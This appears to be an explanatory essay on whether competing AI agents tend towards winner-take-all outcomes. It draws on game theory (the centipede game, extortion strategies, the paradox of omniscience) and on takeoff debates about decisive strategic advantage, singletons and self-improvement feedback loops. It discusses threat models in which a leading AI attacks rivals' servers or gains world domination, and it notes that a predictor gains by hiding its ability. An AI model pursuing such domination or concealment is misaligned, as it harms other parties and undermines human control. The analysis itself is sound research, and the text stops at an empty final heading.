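# Winner-take-all dynamics among AI agents, and how far idealised game theory can be trusted

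## What the question is and the game theory it needs

A competition is winner-take-all when a small difference in ability or timing gives one party nearly everything. Economists use the phrase for markets in which a slightly better product ends up with almost every customer. Writers on artificial intelligence use it for the more drastic possibility that the most capable of several competing AI agents would dominate the rest. An agent here is a program that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, and most of today's agents run on large language models (LLMs).

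Suppose ten AI agents trade in the same market, each for a different owner and with the same starting capital. One forecasts prices slightly better than the other nine and makes money on most of its trades. Does it end up with all the money, or just a somewhat larger share? Could it gain the power to shut the other nine down? The answers depend on whether the leader can use its profits to improve its forecasts, whether the other nine can copy it or combine against it, how much of each trade's result is luck, and whether anything stops one agent from attacking another's servers.

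Arguments about such cases rely heavily on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists get their most precise results by assuming that players know everything relevant and never make mistakes. Real agents, human or artificial, are not like that, so we need to ask both whether the stronger agent takes everything in the model and whether the model helps predict what real agents will do.

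### Three meanings of "winning"

An agent can win in three senses. It can beat an opponent in a match, which means only that it scores more in that contest. It, or its type, can take over a population or a market, so that nearly all the copies, customers or money end up with it. Or it can permanently disable its rivals. People easily confuse these, usually by drawing conclusions about domination from evidence about matches. A small example shows why this is a mistake, but some terms need defining first.

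A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for every player in every possible outcome. The payoff is a number representing how much the player values that outcome. A strategy is a plan that specifies a player's move in every situation that could arise. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero, so one player can gain only if another loses. Chess is zero-sum, unlike most commerce.

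The best-known game that isn't zero-sum is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A does better by defecting (5 against 3). If B defects, A also does better by defecting (1 against 0). B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome for the players, and here their combined payoff is 2, the lowest in the table.

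In a repeated game the same players meet round after round and can react to what happened before, and this changes a good deal. Suppose A cooperates until B defects and then defects for ever, and suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another. If B always cooperates it can expect 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − *w*). If B defects from the start it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). The two are equal at *w* = 1/2. So whenever another round is more likely than not, B has a selfish reason to cooperate. (The repeated game also leaves room for strategies that extort an opponent.)

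Suppose ten agents play a tournament in which each meets every other agent for ten rounds. Five of them always defect. The other five play tit for tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the opponent's last move. A defector that meets a tit-for-tat player gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining nine, so it wins 14 to 9. Two defectors draw at 10 each, so no defector loses a match. But two tit-for-tat players get 30 each when they meet. Over the whole tournament, each defector collects 4 × 10 + 5 × 14 = 110 points, while each tit-for-tat player collects 4 × 30 + 5 × 9 = 165. If more points bring more customers or copies, the tit-for-tat players spread, even though none of them won a match.

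The scores depend on the mix of strategies. A lone tit-for-tat player among nine defectors scores 81, while each defector scores 94. The game has no move that disables another agent, so after either tournament all ten agents return for the next one in working order, whatever their scores.

### What an idealised game assumes

An idealised game, as the term applies here, is a model in which players know the rules and payoffs, reason without limit, never err and can predict one another. It usually has two players. Each assumption has a relaxation that removes it:

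| Assumption | What it means | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs | Everyone knows what each outcome is worth to everyone | Uncertainty about the others' aims or strength |
| Unlimited reasoning | Any calculation, however long, is free | Bounded rationality: limits on computation, memory or foresight |
| No errors | Players make the moves they intend and see the others' moves correctly | Noise: random error in making or observing moves, or chance in who wins |
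| Accurate prediction | Each player foresees what the others will do | Beliefs that players form from evidence, and that can be wrong |
| Two players | No third party can take a side | More players, who can form coalitions |
| Fixed rules | Nobody can add a move, leave, or alter the payoffs | Moves from outside the game, such as sabotage, copying, new entrants or a regulator |

Relaxing an idealised assumption affects some games' results more than others. The result of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is robust because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a player needs no forecast of its opponent and hardly any reasoning. Other results require each player to be sure of what the other is sure of, through many levels, and a little doubt at any level can overturn them.

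### The centipede game

The standard example of such a chain is the centipede game. Robert Rosenthal introduced it in 1981 to show how counter-intuitive the reasoning can get, as *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) recounts. In one version two piles of coins, of 4 and 1, lie in front of player A. A can take the larger pile, which leaves the smaller one to B and ends the game, or pass both piles across the table. Every pass doubles both piles. B then has the same choice, and so on. With four decisions the sums look like this:

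| Decision | Who decides | Gets by taking | Gets by passing, if the other player takes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 32 | 16 (the game ends with this pass) |

If both players pass every time, A finishes with 64 coins and B with 16.

Backward induction means solving the game from its last decision. At decision 4, B would get 32 coins by taking and 16 by passing, so B takes. At decision 3, A foresees this and expects 8 from passing, so A takes 16. At decision 2, B foresees that and expects 4 from passing, so B takes 8. At decision 1, A expects 2 from passing, so A takes 4 and the game ends immediately, leaving B with 1. The same reasoning rules out cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when both sides know which round is the last.

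This outcome is what theorists call the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that also holds at decisions the players never reach. It stays the same under changes to the game that might well sway a player. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives language models six-decision versions of the game, including one that ends with an equal split, to encourage passing, and another whose ending encourages players to take before their opponent does. The equilibrium in both is to take at the first decision. It is also the same in longer games, though length may affect how players behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) adds a ten-decision game to a six-decision one to give backward induction more opportunity to fail.

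Most people don't play this way. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) tested human subjects on a version with an escalating pile of money, in which every standard equilibrium concept predicted that the first mover would take at once. EconPort, an economics teaching site, reports that first movers did so in 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of high-payoff games. According to a Caltech account of the research, one subject out of 138 took the money at every opportunity. Most people passed on their first move, players became more likely to take as the game went on, and most games ended after one or two passes.

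So the theory is roughly right about the end of the game and badly wrong about the beginning. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will pass at decision 2, in which case A plans to take the 16 coins at decision 3. Passing is then worth 2(1 − *p*) + 16*p* to A. If *p* exceeds 1/7, this is more than the 4 coins A would get by taking immediately. Because the piles double, A has reason to pass, without being confused or generous, even if it thinks there is only about a 15% chance that B will fail to follow the argument to the end, or has followed it and doesn't care.

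McKelvey and Palfrey explained their data similarly, with a model in which around 5% of players are altruists, which gives the selfish majority a reason to pass early on too. It is unclear whether better reasoners would follow the theory more closely. Experiments with chess grandmasters, whose profession requires looking ahead and reasoning backwards, have produced contradictory results. All the grandmasters in a 2009 experiment took at the first chance, but none of the sixteen in a 2010 experiment did.

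This matters for AI agents because greater reasoning power fixes only one of the assumptions. An agent that can carry out backward induction perfectly still has to decide whether its opponent will, and in the four-decision game it should pass if it thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the opponent won't. The agent that judges its opponent better would then win the coins, even if the other is better at logic.

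### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The literature has two terms for permanent disablement on the largest scale, both from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the older term, "singleton", as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

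A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person), or a moral code that had spread everywhere and enforced itself. The wishes of many people or of very few could shape it, so in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom separated the chance of a singleton from the chance that a small group captures the future.

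The other term is "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Bostrom coined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a superiority, in technology and in other respects, that is "sufficient to enable" the leading project "to achieve complete world domination". A singleton is one possible result of using this advantage, and Bostrom treats whether the leader would use it as a separate question.

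In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale objects to separating ability from will. He argues that a weapon its owner would never fire, even in retaliation, can hardly count as decisive. His test requires an actor to have both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. This is easier to apply than "world domination". For AI agents, though, there is a good case for keeping ability and will separate, because an agent's capabilities are usually easier to measure than its aims.

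Either definition sets a high bar, which changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may require far more than the power to destroy. The American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s illustrates this. Pimpale treats it as a close analogue of being first to superintelligence. But a commenter in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, doubted that the early bombs would have been enough for domination, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942.

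The bar also depends on what rivals can still do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) keeps Bostrom's definition and argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) might become a de facto world government. It considers a private company the least likely to do so, because the company's government could take control. Other countries could respond to a government's project by threatening war or withholding components for chip-making.

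Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini call a future shaped by a single superintelligence unipolar and one shaped by several multipolar. Several writers have expected one winner. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that a singleton would eventually form, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, held that a self-improving AI could take off within days or hours. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will confer a decisive economic and military advantage. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that futures with several powers deserve serious attention, but concedes that most scenarios with short timelines lean unipolar. Pimpale thinks that AI built on present methods would improve slowly enough for several projects to rise together. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano,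 commenting in KatjaGrace's thread, agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive lead, especially if it surprised the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

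## When a small lead grows and when it shrinks

Suppose two AI agents improve themselves in exactly the same way, but one of them started a few months earlier. Whether the gap between them widens or closes depends on how strongly an agent's present ability speeds up its further progress. A simple growth rule expresses this:

dS/dt = k · S^p

Here S is an agent's capability, dS/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. If the exponent p is 0, a more capable agent improves no faster than a less capable one. If p is 1, an agent with twice the capability improves twice as fast, and if p is 2, four times as fast.

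### Three cases

If both agents have the same k and start at the same capability, but the second starts L months later, it follows the first one's path L months behind. The ratio of the leader's capability to the second agent's at any moment is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown over the previous L months. That factor depends on the leader's percentage growth rate, (dS/dt)/S = k · S^(p − 1).

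When p is below 1, that rate falls as S rises. The leader keeps growing, but by a smaller factor in each stretch of L months, so the ratio falls towards 1. Take p = 1/2, k = 1/2 and a starting capability of 1, which gives S = (1 + t/4)² after t months. With a 4-month lag, the leader has reached 4 when its rival starts at 1. A year later the leader is at 25 and the rival is at 16. The difference has tripled, from 3 to 9, but the ratio has dropped from 4 to about 1.6.

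When p equals 1, capability grows at a constant percentage rate and doubles every d months, where d = 0.69/k. The leader stays 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival, where L is the lag in months. A 4-month lag makes the leader twice as capable if the doubling time is 4 months, and 2⁴ = 16 times as capable if it is 1 month.

When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with capability S, and S goes to infinity at a finite date. With p = 2, k = 1/24 and a starting capability of 1, S = 24/(24 − t), where t is in months. After 23 months the leader's capability is 24, and that of a rival 4 months behind is 4.8. One month later the leader's capability becomes infinite, while the rival's reaches 6.

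The table shows the leader's capability divided by its rival's when the rival is 4 months behind. The constant k differs between rows to keep the numbers round, so only the trend along each row matters.

| Months since the rival started | 0 | 4 | 12 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| p = 1, doubling every 4 months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| p = 2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

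No real agent becomes infinitely capable, so if p is above 1, the rule must eventually break down as chips, electricity or ideas run short. The leader's advantage depends on how far it gets before that happens.

In all three cases the rival stays exactly L months behind. If some dangerous ability, such as breaking into any rival's servers, appears at a fixed level of S, the leader has it alone for L months, whatever p is. (Whether it would pay to attack in those months is a separate question.)

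Being a better learner is also different from having a head start. If both agents start together but the leader's k is 10% higher, the ratio levels off at 1.1², or 1.21, when p = 1/2. When p = 1, it grows without limit, though slowly. If the leader doubles every 4 months and its rival every 4.4, the ratio takes 44 months to double.

### The case for a runaway leader

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that the outcome depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If each step needs exponentially more computing power than the last, self-improvement stalls. If returns are large, the first AI to sustain them leaves everyone else behind. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* sets out the same argument and adds that the early stages could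 be hard to detect, because the AI might need few outside inputs.

Yudkowsky's illustration was the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give a factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

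Both of these are exponential growth, with p = 1, and the difference between a manageable reactor and a disaster is the doubling time. The doubling time also determines how much a lead matters. Yudkowsky imagined a leading AI whose nearest competitor is only seven days behind. If the doubling time is four months, the leader is about 4% ahead. If it is one day, the leader is ahead by a factor of 128. So a runaway is possible without p above 1, but only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead.

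Yudkowsky also gave a reason why p might be above 1. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, and then start running on the computers they are improving, the next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. This corresponds to p = 2 in the growth rule. Yudkowsky didn't trust these numbers, and concluded only that researchers who can speed up their own thinking ought to beat the old 18-month trend.

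His historical evidence is harder to apply. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger brains apparently didn't require exponentially more effort. But natural selection didn't become more capable as the brains it produced did, so this is evidence about how hard brains are to improve, and only indirectly about p. He also listed cases that point the other way, such as chess programs, which need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in playing strength. Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covers all these cases.

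### Why rivals might keep up

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. In Yudkowsky's summary of this view, which he says Hanson hasn't confirmed, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. Hanson thought the world economy might eventually double in anywhere from a month to a year. At the monthly rate, a project four months behind the leader would have a sixteenth of the leader's capability if it got no improvements from others. The economy would therefore speed up together, as Hanson expected, only if improvements spread between projects.

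Yudkowsky accepted that this was the crux. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3% because knowledge crosses national borders, so China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Genes did not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees fell further behind. Whether AI projects resemble countries or species depends on whether one project's improvements work in another's system, and on whether selling them is profitable. An AI might earn more by selling an innovation to thousands of others than by using it alone, much as a novelist sells a book instead of keeping it. But an owner would not sell a discovery at any price if it let them take over the world within seconds.

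Yudkowsky expected the species-like outcome, partly because the AI designs of 2013 were diverse and incompatible. He conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing, which moved him some way towards Hanson's view. Most leading agents today are language models of broadly similar design, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could dominate even if progress were gradual and widespread. He started from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During the last three centuries, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3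 to 3 years should be enough, and he thought technology projects were normally about a year apart. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

He later retracted the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps its ideas secret, the leader's surplus of ideas grows but its lead in months stays the same. Similarly, if two identical cars accelerate down a ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. The growth rule gives the same result. If most new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind behind both cars, and the distance between the cars grows a little while the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

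Suppose the leader has twice as many ideas as its rival and doubles its stock every 4 months. Public discoveries reach both projects and supply 90% of the leader's new ideas. Each project also finds ideas of its own in proportion to its stock. After a year the leader has eight times as many ideas as it started with, but only about 8% more than the rival. The rival reaches the leader's one-year total within another 13 days.

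Kokotajlo kept part of his view and still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Size also mattered to Christiano, whom *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents as the heir to Hanson's gradualism. According to Kokotajlo, he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. A party that produces a large share of all new ideas gets proportionally less of its progress from outside ideas that also help its rivals.

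### Copying, chips and training runs

Knowledge also spreads outside public research. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Spies steal designs, insiders leak them, and competitors study released products to see how they work. Secrecy has a mixed record. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

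Suppose the rival in the earlier example, which doubles every 4.4 months while the leader doubles every 4, also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying. The ratio of leader to rival then stops growing and settles at about 1.16, where copying balances the leader's faster research. If research becomes ten times faster on both sides but copying doesn't speed up, the ratio settles at about 2.6.

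The strongest surviving part of Kokotajlo's argument concerns leaks and spying. He expected them to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. If he is right, faster progress widens the leader's margin. But he later said it's unclear whether this outweighs the effect of public ideas.

The growth rule also assumes continuous improvement, but developers train large models in runs that can last months. This is partly why Pimpale expects slower progress than early writers, who imagined hand-programmed AI that needed no lengthy training. Long runs also make a short lead intermittent. Suppose each run takes 4 months and doubles capability. A developer one month ahead would then repeatedly be twice as capable as its rival for one month and level with it for the next three. Two equally good developers with different schedules would take turns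 leading, so a ranking on any one day is weak evidence of who is pulling away.

Rivals that buy chips from the same suppliers get each hardware improvement at about the same time, so these improvements do little to widen a lead unless one rival buys up the supply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a feedback loop that better software alone would sustain, on a constant amount of hardware.

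A developer with better algorithms may not be able to extend its lead if those algorithms need more hardware to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithmic improvements so far have mostly helped at large scale. It illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once algorithmic quality exceeds compute, a developer that leads in algorithms gains nothing from improving them further until it gets more chips.

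### What a few months are worth now

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the ingredients of AI progress are growing. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The last two columns apply the formula for p = 1 to the yearly rates.

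| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ratio from a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, pretraining | 3× | 7.6 months | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all of training (low estimate) | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all of training (high estimate) | 10× | 3.6 months | 2.2 |
| AI computing capacity worldwide | 3.3× | 7 months | 1.5 |
| Compute used to train notable models | 4–5× | 5–6 months | 1.6–1.7 |

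None of these ratios is close to 16. The training-compute figure is uncertain for recent models because developers have released little information about them since 2024.

These are also growth rates of inputs, and it isn't obvious how much doubling them improves an agent's abilities. One measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 4.5 points each time compute doubles. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. A 4-month lag then amounts to five or six points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

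The same race looks like p = 1 when measured in units of compute and p = 0 when measured on the index, where both rivals gain a constant number of points per year and the ratio of their scores drifts towards 1. The lead in months is the same on either scale, so it is the safest of the three measures.

### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

Steady doubling in the past doesn't show that p equals 1 for an AI that improves itself, because developers have also been adding staff and chips every year. The test is whether the steady doubling would continue if they stopped adding them. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They then ask by what percentage the speed of algorithmic progress rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, which is the exponent p for algorithms.

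Two effects determine p. The first is that past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect alone leaves p well below 1. The second, which is new to AI, is that better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find still better algorithms.

To estimate the strength of the whole loop, Cunningham and colleagues note that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled per year, so 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency. Given the 6.5 points above, the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

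Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so p was probably below 1 over this period. Under the growth rule, a head start loses its value when p is below 1.

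That result is rough because it relies on engineers' opinions of their own productivity and on growth rates from before coding agents became common. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop appears to be getting stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

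But AI may stop helping once the easy improvements have been made. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent optimising an algorithm to a robot picking apples, and start from the common observation that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can help. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute tenfold reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1. Even a thousandfold cut leaves the total above 1, so the overall gain can never exceed a factor of two.

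In such a case p might exceed 1 for a while and then fall below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The first developer to enter the spurt would pull ahead, then stall at the bottleneck while the others caught up, unless it had found a way to use its temporary lead. They also think AI is more likely, in the near term, to speed up in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, than in every field at once. An agent could then be far ahead of its rivals at improving algorithms but barely ahead at negotiating a contract.

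## What a perfect predictor can force from its opponent

If one agent becomes far better than the others at predicting what its opponents will do, the value of that lead depends on the game. A goalkeeper who always knew where the ball was going would save nearly every penalty. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, prediction is worthless because defecting is always better. In the repeated dilemma, a player can profit from predicting how its opponent will adapt, even if it can't predict any individual move.

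### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that simple strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can let one player impose an unfair split on the other. Most researchers had assumed that no such strategy existed.

They considered strategies that depend only on the previous round, which has four possible outcomes. Player A's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating in the next round: p₁ if both players cooperated, p₂ if A cooperated and B defected, p₃ if A defected and B cooperated, and p₄ if both defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0).

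Now let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over a very long game. A cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. But we can also work out how often A cooperates from its strategy, as p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄. These must be equal, since the second count only leaves out the first round, which makes no difference in the long run. Therefore:

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

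This holds whatever B does, and A chooses all four coefficients. If A makes them proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs, that combination must average to zero. Press and Dyson reached the same result through a determinant (a number computed from a square table of numbers) that A can set to zero, so they called these strategies zero-determinant strategies.

Suppose A wants to gain three times as much as B, counting gains from the 1 point that each gets from mutual defection. Then (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1) has to average zero. Call this quantity the imbalance. The strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) does the job:

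| Last round | A's payoff | B's payoff | Imbalance | A's probability of cooperating next | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only A cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only B cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every coefficient is 1/26 of the imbalance in its row, so the imbalance averages zero. B's gain is always a third of A's, so B can raise its own payoff only by raising A's three times as much. B does best by always cooperating. A then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. A averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or 3.73, and B averages 21/11, or 1.91.

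A can choose other extortion factors. These are the average payoffs when B responds by always cooperating:

| Extortion factor | A's average | B's average | B's gain over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| No upper limit | approaches 4.33 | approaches 1.00 | approaches 0 |

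The greedier A is, the less reason B has to cooperate. But in Press and Dyson's simulations, even a factor of 5 worked when B improved its strategy in small steps. They tried many versions, varying how easily B could change each part of its strategy, and B always reached the payoffs in the table. They didn't prove that this must always happen.

A longer memory doesn't help B. The equation holds however B chooses its moves, so the imbalance would still average zero even if B based them on the last thousand rounds.

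A zero-determinant strategy can also fix B's payoff at any value from 1 to 3. If A plays (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4), B averages exactly 2 whatever it does. But A can't fix its own payoff. With this strategy, A averages 3.67 if B always cooperates and 0.75 if B always defects. Since B gets the same payoff either way, it has no selfish reason to cooperate.

### Refusing the split

Extortion works on an opponent that adjusts its own play to score more and treats A's strategy as fixed. Press and Dyson call this an "evolutionary" player, in contrast to one with a theory of mind, which sees A as an agent that might change its strategy in response.

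A player with a theory of mind can refuse to be extorted. If B always defects, A soon defects every time too, and both average 1 point per round. This makes the game an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both worse off. Under an extortion factor of 3, B loses 0.91 points and A loses 2.73 in each round that B refuses. If B refuses for 100 rounds and A then gives in and plays fairly, B has lost about 91 points, but it now gets 3 per round instead of 1.91 and makes up the loss within another 84 rounds.

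Refusing works for B only if A notices and cares. Press and Dyson imagine that A sets the extortion strategy running and then leaves. B then gains nothing by refusing, however well it understands what is happening. So A is in a stronger position if it can't react, provided that B knows this.

If both players understand the mathematics, they have a better option. In Press and Dyson's *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge, Press describes a treaty in which each player fixes the other's average score at 3. Neither can gain by cheating, because neither controls its own score, and each can punish the other by lowering its score.

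In the same exchange, the writer William Poundstone announced that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all", in contrast to the tournaments of the 1980s, where tit for tat had done best. The mathematician Mike Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the paper astounding but thought this way of advertising it was wrong. Tit for tat had succeeded by collecting points from many partners. Extortion works on a single opponent, and works best on one that adapts without reasoning about the extorter's strategy, which doesn't settle how extorters fare in a population.

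Extortion fails even against tit for tat, which has no theory of mind and just copies its opponent's last move. Tit for tat is a zero-determinant strategy with a factor of 1, so it forces both players' average scores to be equal. If A's gain must be three times B's and also equal to it, both gains must be zero. The players end up defecting for ever, with 1 point each.

### The paradox of omniscience

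In some games perfect prediction does actual harm to the player who has it. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Steven Brams, a political scientist, ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 4 |
| **A goes straight** | A gets 4, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

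Suppose A can predict B's choice perfectly, and B knows it. If B swerves, A will foresee this and go straight, which leaves B with 2. If B goes straight, A will foresee that and swerve to avoid the crash, so B gets 4. B therefore goes straight, and A has to swerve. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) count six such games among the two-player games in which each player has two options and strictly ranks the four outcomes.

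The prediction needn't be perfect. Brams and Kilgour give a general test for a predictor that is right with probability *p* and acts on its prediction. If we treat the ranks in Chicken as payoffs, going straight is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to B and swerving is worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so going straight is better for B whenever *p* is above 1/2.

A real crash is much worse than the other outcomes, so we can change each driver's payoff for crashing from 1 to −100. B should now go straight only if A predicts correctly more than about 98% of the time. At 95% accuracy, B swerves and A averages 3.95. At 99%, B goes straight and A averages only 0.98, because A usually swerves and occasionally crashes. Raising A's accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore cuts its average payoff by about three-quarters.

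All this depends on B knowing about A's ability, which Brams makes a condition of the paradox in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. A could therefore avoid the loss by hiding how well it predicts. Brams also proposed resolving the paradox by letting players continue with moves and countermoves after their first choices. Jordan (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games.

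In other games, a reputation for prediction helps. Suppose B can keep or break an agreement, and A can rely on it or take precautions. If A relies on the agreement, B gets 4 for breaking it and 3 for keeping it. If A takes precautions, B gets 2 for breaking it and 1 for keeping it. Breaking it is therefore better for B whatever A does. But if A predicts B's choice correctly more than 75% of the time, and relies on the agreement only when it expects B to keep it, B does better by keeping it. This is one of eight games in which Brams and Kilgour find that good prediction leads to a cooperative outcome, and the predictor never ends up with a lower-ranked outcome than its opponent in any of them. They use a game of this type to model the 2015 dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

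### Commitment races

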